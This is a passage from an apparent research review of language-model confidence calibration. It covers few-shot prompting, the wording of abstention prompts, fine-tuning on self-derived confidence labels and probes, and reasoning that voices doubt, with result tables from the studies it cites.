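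Even if the signal exists, it may reflect how hard a type of question is rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. The labels taught only the difficulty of each sub-task, because right and wrong answers within a sub-task had the same label. A model that copied them perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each sub-task, however well it did across sub-tasks. During fine-tuning, GPT-3 kept getting closer to the labels after its confidence had stopped improving as a guide to individual answers, and sometimes while its confidence was becoming a worse guide. Lin and colleagues used this to decide when to stop training.

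Models may still use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they are trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, gave models invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether they could draw inferences such as reversing a stated relation. With the same data, prompting generally led to more flexible inferences, with some exceptions. However, these tests did not measure whether models can doubt their own answers. A model can reverse a relation using only the text in its prompt, but to judge its own answer it needs information that the examples don't contain.

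### When a few examples are too few

The improvement at 25 examples raises the question of what happens with fewer, since most prompts contain only a handful. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave LLaMA models up to eight examples of a task and measured the probability that the models assigned to their answers. The examples contained no confidence labels, so this was a test of what ordinary demonstrations do to a model's confidence. Accuracy and calibration error often rose together with the first few examples. Some results for the 30-billion-parameter model, with the number of examples in brackets:

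| Task | Accuracy (0) | Accuracy (1) | Accuracy (8) | ECE (0) | ECE (1) | ECE (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.289 |
| OpenBook QA, science questions | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.662 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.191 |
| AGNews, sorting news by topic | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.855 | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.047 |

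On film reviews, calibration got worse with one example but had recovered by eight. On Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, calibration stayed much worse than with no examples. The examples in those two tasks included written explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before answering, which may have made it more certain of whatever answer the explanation led to. On AGNews, by contrast, a single example improved both measures.

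The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. With eight different examples, the 7-billion-parameter model classified 95% of film reviews correctly, with an ECE of 0.064. Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of filling the same space by repeating one example. Accuracy fell to 82% and 61%, and ECE rose to 0.111 and 0.219.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, with and without three worked examples from the same dataset. They compared each stated probability with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. The table gives the resulting Brier scores on TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

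| Model | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

The examples helped all three models slightly on GSM8K and hurt all three on TriviaQA. Random confidence figures would have scored 0.2745 for Olmo on TriviaQA, better than its score with the examples. The low scores on GSM8K mostly reflect how easy the problems were for these models. Without examples, the correlation between stated confidence and actual success rate on GSM8K was only 0.06 to 0.25, so stated confidence was a poor guide to which problems the models might get wrong.

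Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Lin and colleagues, who saw no clear improvement until 25 examples. The tasks also differed, because GPT-3 judged an answer it had already given, whereas these models judged a question before answering it. But the new results make it less likely that a few examples are enough to bring out a signal already present in the model. A linear probe scored between 0.10 and 0.12 on TriviaQA for all three models, so Olmo and Qwen3 in particular contained far more information about their chances of answering correctly than they stated.

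Even though the probe was trained on thousands of labelled questions, what it learned was fairly specific to them. When Yang and colleagues trained Olmo's probe on GSM8K and applied it to TriviaQA, it scored 0.2924, worse than random numbers would. A model may therefore contain separate clues to its accuracy in different subjects instead of one general measure of confidence. If so, examples from one subject wouldn't help much in another.

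### Showing a model its own record

The examples so far showed the model what confidence to state. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead showed a model how its own past confidence had turned out. The model first plays a game of 50 four-choice questions, stating a confidence *c* with each answer. It scores 30 × log₂(4*c*) if the answer is right and 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3) if it is wrong. A confidence of 25%, the right confidence for a blind guess, scores zero either way. At 90%, the model gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187.

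Like the Brier score, this rule rewards a model for stating its real chance of being right. The model sees a record of the game in the prompt before each new question, but no training takes place, so its weights don't change. For each round, the record lists the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer and the score. It also includes running averages and a verdict such as "overconfident". The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step.

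Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, the method cut ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. But Fang and colleagues also tested its two parts separately:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

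Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't target confidence but makes the answers more accurate. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises towards its stated confidence. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Given only the question, it got 12.8% right, with an ECE of 0.833, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 96%. The full method raised its accuracy to 82.2% and reduced its ECE to 0.106. If its confidence had stayed at 96%, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced ECE to about 0.14.

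The record had some effect of its own: adding it to step-by-step reasoning cut average ECE from 0.166 to 0.130. But it seems to have worked mainly by shifting the general level of confidence. Used alone, it raised AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, which had been barely better than chance, and lowered it for o3-mini (0.720 to 0.684) and gpt-oss-20B (0.721 to 0.692). The last two models became slightly better calibrated, but their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. This might be expected, because the record shows that a model is generally overconfident but contains nothing about the question at hand.

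Other results also suggest that the model learns something simple from the record. In tests on two of the models, ten rounds worked about as well as 50, and 100 rounds made Llama's calibration worse on one dataset. Changing the scoring rule also made little difference. Fang and colleagues tried an alternative in which a right answer gains *c* − 0.25 and a wrong one loses the same amount, and the difference in ECE averaged only 0.011. This alternative doesn't reward honest confidence, though they say it does. A model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise its expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed. Since the record worked almost as well with a rule that rewards exaggeration, the useful part was probably the list of right and wrong answers beside the confidence figures, not the incentive.

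### When abstention follows the wording

A prompt can also lead a model to abstain, and its wording can matter more than the model's uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The models abstained nearly as often when an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", replaced "Unknown". They chose "Unknown" about equally often regardless of its position in the list, and usually abstained on the same problems when asked again.

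Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, which Ling and colleagues take as proof that the abstentions reflected bias and not inability. That conclusion is too strong, because guessing would get 50% right on true-or-false problems, so a model could score 66% by solving about a third of them and guessing on the rest. The extra option did make the models abstain too often, but 66% is well below their usual 79.4%, so the problems they abstained on were harder for them than average. They also abstained more often as the number of reasoning steps increased.

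The meaning of the option is also unclear. In the two datasets that Ling and colleagues used, the original label "Unknown" means that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true. A model that chose the option may have been making a logical mistake rather than admitting doubt. That would explain why the models, when asked, attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the problem rather than their own ability. The random word wasn't necessarily meaningless to the models either, since in one response a model chose "Cerulean" explicitly "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

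The effect has limits. An added "Unknown" option received at most 7.4% of answers on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. Among instruction-tuned Gemma models, the larger ones abstained less. Ling and colleagues attribute the problem to instruction tuning, where examples of abstaining because a question is unanswerable look the same as examples of abstaining because it is too hard for the model.

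A stricter test is to tell the model exactly when it should abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a rule under which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a stated amount *t*. If *t* is 0.75, abstaining is worth more than answering unless the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. Moon put this rule to 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions, and varied the wording:

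| Instruction | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| The rule at 75% | 20% |
| The rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| The rule, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| The rule restated with penalties for wrong answers | 24% |
| The rule restated with points for "I don't know" | 35% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
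| Say "I don't know" if you don't know, with no threshold | 55% |

These instructions describe abstention differently, but all those with a threshold call for the same decisions. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but it had little effect. With the line that offers "I abstain", the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points from 93%, where it had little room to rise. Without that line, it fell by 5.5 points from 24%.

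The models' decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. On an average of 13.5% of questions, the models' decisions across five thresholds did not fit any fixed estimate of their chance of being right. For one version, the figure was 40%.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chances, so Moon also tested them with a prompt that stated the probability that their answer was correct, along with the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt described a quiz in the abstract and left out the question and answer. Some larger models responded much more to the stated probability, but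 the threshold still had little effect on their decisions about their own answers.

The models had some usable information about their accuracy. Moon asked them whether each answer was correct, adjusted the probability they gave to "True" using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At a 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, whereas the models answered only 7% when offered "I abstain". However, the method needs suitable data. When adjusted on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse at a 75% threshold than answering no questions.

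Moon's results come from fairly small models. In the study that proposed the rule, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Fine-tuning did not clearly solve the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, the model did not score detectably better than the best of three prompting methods, one of which used eight worked examples. A small change to the prompt also removed most of the model's caution. At 75% it answered about 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%.

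## Fine-tuning on confidence labels

Lin and colleagues based each confidence label on GPT-3's success rate for that type of arithmetic question. Later studies label each question separately, so a model can learn that one trivia question is harder for it than another.

### How researchers build the labels

To make a training example from the question about the Han Solo film, a researcher asks the model the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and grades each answer against a key. If the model answers "Solo" seven times and gives other titles three times, its success rate is 70%, so the training example consists of the question, the answer "Solo" and the words "Confidence: 70%". The researcher repeats this for a thousand or more questions and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the examples. Afterwards the model states its confidence alongside a single answer,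 without the need for ten samples.

Another model might get the same question right once in ten attempts, and its label would be 10%. Basing labels on the student's own accuracy removes the mismatch that Schulman described between the demonstrator's knowledge and the student's. A student that knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions gets high labels on those 50 and low labels on the rest, whatever a demonstrator knows. Researchers often keep the model's most frequent answer in the example even when it is wrong, because substituting the right one would again train the model to state facts it has not learned.

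Ten samples give only a rough label. If the model's true success rate is 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 percentage points, so a label of 60% or 80% is nearly as likely as 70%. With 50 samples, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

The 70% label describes the question, so the three wrong answers would get it too. A researcher could instead label each answer by its own grade, 100% if right and 0% if wrong. But SFT teaches a model to reproduce text in the proportions found in its training data. A model that can't tell its right answers to this question from its wrong ones would write "100%" in 70% of attempts and "0%" in the others, much as Gao's student wrote two different dates for the bridge.

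The fine-tuning method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* averages the two kinds of label, the question's success rate and the answer's grade. Right answers to the Han Solo question would get 85% and wrong ones 35%, which still average 70% over the ten attempts. The method trains the model on the confidence figures for all its answers but on the reasoning for only the right ones, so the model learns to give its errors low confidence without learning to repeat them. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), who train with rewards, argue that the label should depend on when the model states its confidence. They would use the success rate before reasoning, when the model can judge only the question, and the answer's grade afterwards, when it can also judge what it has written.

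The grades need to come from outside the model, but they needn't be perfect. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this with stored records of past attempts instead of fine-tuning. Grades from another language model, which agreed with the answer key 91% of the time, kept most of the records' value. When the model graded itself, the records worked worse than ungraded ones, because it misgraded exactly the answers it was confidently wrong about.

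The training set must also contain questions that the model gets wrong. Cacioli (2026) found this through a failed experiment, reported in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions but, to avoid teaching errors, trained only on the 1,107 whose most frequent answer was right. Nearly all the labels on these questions were high. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the level of chance.

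Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same labels, shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501. Both training sets contained the same answers and the same set of confidence figures, so learning the format can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that examples can teach a model when to doubt, provided the labels match its own performance.

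However, the successful run was an unplanned follow-up, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The model also stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time, because it had got most training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was far too extreme.

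### From a separate judge to a stated figure

The case for training over prompting dates largely from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They tested open models of the LLaMA and Mistral families on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the answer options removed. With prompting alone, stronger models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. The best prompted model was worse than the weakest fine-tuned one at separating right answers from wrong ones.

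Kapoor and colleagues graded answers from six models and trained each model to classify its own answers as right or wrong. The probability a model gave to "right" served as its confidence. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler methods and were almost as useful as 20,000. Leaving the model unchanged and training only a small classifier on its internal activity worked less well, especially when questions came without answer options. In a trial with 181 people, users relied more on high-confidence answers when the scores were informative, and largely ignored random scores.

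Some newer models are less overconfident without any such training. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a leader in July, was off by 0.1 points on average. That result covers one narrow task, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) still found an average stated confidence of 88%.

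Kapoor and colleagues use one set of weights to write the answer and another to estimate whether it is right, and they left combining the two to future work. Refusal tuning trains the model to express doubt in the answer itself. In R-Tuning, an early version, researchers check the model's answers against a key and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each training example accordingly. Two phrases can't distinguish a 55% chance of being right from a 95% chance, so other studies train the model to write its confidence as a number.

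### New subjects and new forms of question

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested how well trained confidence estimates carry over to new kinds of question. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They then tested the models on three unseen datasets: MetaMedQA (medical cases), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and TruthfulQA (which pairs a true answer with a popular misconception).

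For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured consistency, the share that matched the most frequent answer. The label was the accuracy of the most frequent answer across all questions with that consistency, rather than the simple success rate. On MMLU-Pro, a consistency of 8 out of 10 might become a label of only 35%. They also added random noise of up to 5 percentage points to the labels. With the noise, GPT-4.1-mini stated 81 different confidence figures on TriviaQA, compared with 12 without it, but neither calibration nor discrimination changed measurably.

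The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on all three sets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in training) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (in training) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (in training) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
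| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Discrimination improved everywhere, by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training sets and 0.05 on new subjects. About a third of the gain therefore carried over to medicine, law and misconceptions. Accuracy barely changed in the familiar subjects, so the gains there didn't come from better answers.

Calibration transferred less evenly, and on TruthfulQA it got worse. The large improvements on the training sets are also partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which the model's ten answers all agreed, from both the training and the test questions. The remaining questions were harder, so the untrained model looked more overconfident than it would have on the full sets. Training on them may also have taught the model a general level of confidence that was too low for an easier test.

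Steyvers and colleagues also tried using raw consistency, the model's agreement with itself, as the label without converting it to accuracy. AUROC on the training subjects stayed about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher. Consistency was enough to teach the model which answers deserved more confidence, but it needed the grades to learn how much more.

In a second task for expressing confidence, the model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and then answer both. If the model had learned to use a single internal estimate of its chances of being right, training on either task should have helped with the other. The next table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results on the three new subjects. For comparisons, the score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question where its sampled answers had agreed more.

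| Test | No training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (AUROC), TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence (AUROC), MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence (AUROC), LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparison, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparison, MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
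| Comparison, LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training on comparisons alone left stated confidence unchanged or slightly worse, and training on stated confidence alone had the same effect on comparisons. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini the best results throughout. For Llama, combined training improved stated confidence but lowered the average comparison score from 0.69, the score with comparison training alone, to 0.66.

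Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one estimate. That may be right, but the tasks also differ in timing. The model compares two questions before answering either, but states its confidence in an answer after writing it. Finlay and colleagues point out that these are judgements about different things. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model trained to write good confidence percentages will also be good at choosing which question to pass to an expert.

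### Accuracy or consistency

The labels that Steyvers and colleagues used don't show whether a model's answer to a particular question is correct, because a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times gets the same label as one that repeats a right answer. Training on actual accuracy should fix this problem, and Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether it does in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*.

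Researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics never appeared in training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number while the trained ones gave their predictions through an added output.

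Yax and colleagues then compared these predictions with consistency, which they defined from the entropy *H* of the model's probabilities over the *M* options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. The model should predict failure if its predictions track accuracy and success if they track consistency.

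When a trained Qwen model predicted its success on medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was highly confident on many questions that it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the same kind of training gave correlations of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But the confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency again on science or medicine questions. Across all the sets, the further a test question was from the training questions, the more confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

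Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two things. One is a general sense of how settled an answer is, which appears early in training and works on any subject. The other is a record of how well they do on particular kinds of question, which takes longer to learn and applies only to similar questions. This fits the partial transfer in the GPT-4.1-mini results. It also means a model may be overconfident about a firmly held false belief in any subject where nobody has graded its answers. The tests used fairly small models and did not allow step-by-step reasoning, which might expose some of those errors.

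### Labels the student can learn

The grades therefore reintroduce a milder form of Schulman's problem. A success rate comes from the student's own answers, but it also depends on the answer key, which the student doesn't have. If nothing inside the student distinguishes a firm false belief from a firm true one, the student can learn to label them differently only by memorising the training questions.

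Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, derived confidence labels from the internal activity of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on this activity, at the point between the reasoning and the answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. They then sampled the models' reasoning on TriviaQA questions and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. In one trace, Qwen wrote that York was the first British city to be European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and put its confidence at 85%. The probe gave 66%, so the researchers changed the figure wherever it appeared and left the rest of the text unchanged.

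A separate model rejected traces whose tone clashed with the new figure, such as a trace with "definitely true" beside 35%. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the altered traces, and trained other students on the same kind of traces with different labels. The table shows Qwen's results on TriviaQA and its average results on three other sets of factual questions.

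| Source of the labels | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Its original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples giving that answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Probe, for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
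| Probe, averaged over the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

The students reproduced the confidence pattern of their labels, even on datasets they had not trained on. The student trained on the original overconfident figures remained almost as overconfident as the original model, so fine-tuning on traces did little by itself to improve calibration. On 13.4% of questions, the share of matching samples was far below the probe's score and underestimated the model's accuracy by 0.38 on average, and the student trained on those shares also underestimated it.

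The probe students learned more than just to lower their confidence overall. After training, Qwen answered about 75% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 28% of the questions in the other sets. If it had stated 75% confidence on every question, its ECE on those other sets would have been about 0.47, far above the probe students' scores.

The success-rate labels were more accurate than the probe's scores as estimates of how often the model would get a training question right, but they produced a less well-calibrated student. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the typical error was 0.066 for the success-rate labels and 0.255 for the probe's scores. The student trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.109, worse than the original model's 0.085, while the student trained on the probe's scores had an ECE of 0.023.

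To find out why, Xi and colleagues built labels that combined the probe's ranking of the TriviaQA traces with the values of the success rates. A student trained on these labels had an ECE of 0.145 on the other factual sets, which closed about 70% of the gap between the success-rate student and the probe student. The reverse combination, the success-rate ranking with the probe's less extreme values, helped on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. They think the probe's ranking is easier to learn because it depends only on information already inside the model. Cacioli's student also fits this explanation. Its labels were mostly 5% and 95%, but it could separate its answers only into groups that were 22% and 77% right.

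Another method, ConfTuner, trains the final confidence figure directly with a version of the Brier score. It ranked answers better than the probe students on the other factual sets, with an AUROC of 0.815, but was slightly less well calibrated. It also left the reasoning unchanged. When ConfTuner's model mentioned a confidence while reasoning, its final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe student.

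The probe has the same weakness that Yax and colleagues found. When Qwen chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the choices, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the students were confident as well. The probe is also much better at identifying questions the model knows than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. Like Yang and colleagues' probe, such signals transfer poorly between subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

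### Whether this is self-knowledge

The confidence these models learn to express may not depend on information about themselves that other models lack. If it did, a model should predict its own errors better than another model could after the same training. Kapoor and colleagues found the reverse in one case, where Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined this more thoroughly by training Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When shown both the question and Llama's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether the answer was correct, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. When shown only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. However,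 Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

Their other results are more convincing. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. It reached an AUROC of 0.867 at judging its own answers, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on its own graded answers. The version trained on eight models had eight times as many examples, which may account for the gap. But it also reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose graded answers it had not been trained on, compared with 0.853 for a copy trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's answers.

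Moving to new questions was harder than moving to new models. When Xiao and colleagues moved the general version from MMLU to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a version trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895). Its overall level of confidence was less accurate, with an ECE of 0.105 instead of 0.023, but adjusting its confidence scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced ECE to 0.031.

Any capable observer could therefore learn much of what these models learn. Part of it is knowing which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues showed this by replacing the answers in their training data with wrong ones while keeping the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The model still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The rest comes largely from judging whether an answer looks right, which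 depends more on knowledge of the subject than on self-knowledge.

Models without this training show a similar pattern. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 commercial and open models whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident one was barely more likely to do better after the study adjusted for overall differences in ability.

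This doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Yax and colleagues regard consistency as a first-person signal, because the model reads how settled its own answer is. But showing that only the model itself has access to this signal would require evidence that a second model trained on the same labels does worse. Studies that apply this kind of test to behaviour rather than correctness disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

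A well-founded confidence figure is useful to a user whether it comes from introspection or from a record of past results, but the source matters when the model changes. If the figure is based partly on past results, further training that improves the model in one subject could leave its confidence there out of date, and a developer would need to grade new answers and rebuild the labels.

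## Fine-tuning on reasoning that voices doubt

A model that states its confidence after finishing an answer can warn the user but can't repair the answer. Doubt voiced during the reasoning could do both, because the model takes it into account as it continues writing. Kim and colleagues make the strongest case that this kind of doubt is a habit of language, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples. Other researchers have trained models on similar text and found that the models learned the phrases but didn't benefit from using them.

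### Doubt before an error shows

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-correction. In reactive correction, the model responds to a visible sign that something is wrong, as when one model calculated a length as −2200/286 and wrote, "Wait, negative length? That can't be." In proactive correction, the model questions an earlier step without such a sign.

To count both kinds, they had GPT-5 search correct solutions to math problems for cases where the model had first gone wrong and then recovered. Six ordinary models produced at most 44 recoveries each in 4,800 attempts, and most or all of each model's recoveries were reactive. Four reasoning models produced 622 to 755 each, of which 22–35% were proactive. Two of the four had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, so a model can learn this behavior from another model.

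They argue that proactive doubt matters because reasoning often fails without producing a contradiction. GPT-5 labelled 50–83% of the ordinary models' wrong responses as breaking down in some way, for example by repeating themselves, drifting to another topic or building on invented facts. One problem asked for the smallest sphere that could hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. Qwen3-8B-Base tried to find the box with the shortest diagonal, when it needed the longest, and was still restating the same identity at step 245. A version fine-tuned on reasoning full of doubt made the same mistake, but then wrote that it had misread the problem and reached the right answer. The example is better evidence that doubt helps than that errors stay hidden, because the repetition was a visible sign of trouble.

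On average, 24% of a model's doubts fell on wrong reasoning, but the share ranged from 37.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. In both families the share was lower for the larger model, possibly only because larger models make fewer errors. GPT-5 checked 80 responses per model, and only at points where the model voiced doubt, so the 24% figure doesn't show whether the doubts were better timed than chance. If the reasoning was wrong at 24% of all points, doubts placed at random would have done equally well.

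### What a bare cue can do

To test whether doubt helps, Kim and colleagues collected failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. They cut each attempt off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue four times, either directly or after an inserted phrase that didn't identify the error, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrases led to correct answers in about 15% of the failed attempts.

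Some of those rescues would have happened without the cue, because after an early cut the model redoes most of the problem and may succeed by luck. After a cut at 90%, continuing without a cue rescued almost nothing, and the cue's advantage was largest. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked about as well as phrases that also mentioned checking again. The models could therefore find some of their errors when a cue prompted them to look.

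Every attempt in this experiment had failed, however, so every cue was warranted. In ordinary use, a model that habitually doubts itself also interrupts reasoning that is going well. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. If cues correct 15% of the 20 failures, the model gains three problems, but it loses that gain if cues also turn 4% of its successes into failures. The experiment did not measure how often cues turn right answers into wrong ones.

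Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let *H* be the model's uncertainty about the answer, in bits. They assume that each expression of doubt lowers *H* by at least δ while *H* is above a threshold η, and that the model voices doubt with probability at least ρ at every step. Each step then removes at least ρδ bits on average, so the expected number of steps needed to reach the threshold has a limit:

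$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_\eta] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0] - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

Here *H*₀ is the uncertainty at the start and τ is the number of steps. Suppose there are 2.5 bits to remove, the model voices doubt in 5% of steps, and each doubt removes 0.25 bits. The model then needs at most 2.5/(0.05 × 0.25) = 200 steps on average. If it voices doubt half as often, the limit doubles to 400. The formula doesn't include visible errors, which is why Kim and colleagues conclude that even occasional doubt is enough.

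The limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that every doubt is informative. If only one doubt in four removed 0.25 bits and the rest removed nothing, the limit would be 800 steps, and if none did, there would be no limit. The low precision of real doubts doesn't refute the assumption, because rechecking a correct step can also make the model more certain. The proof also assumes that uncertainty never rises between doubts. And because *H* measures how settled the model is, it is zero even when the model is fully convinced of a wrong answer. The theorem therefore shows that doubt can bring a model to a conclusion, but only experiments can show that the conclusion is more often right.

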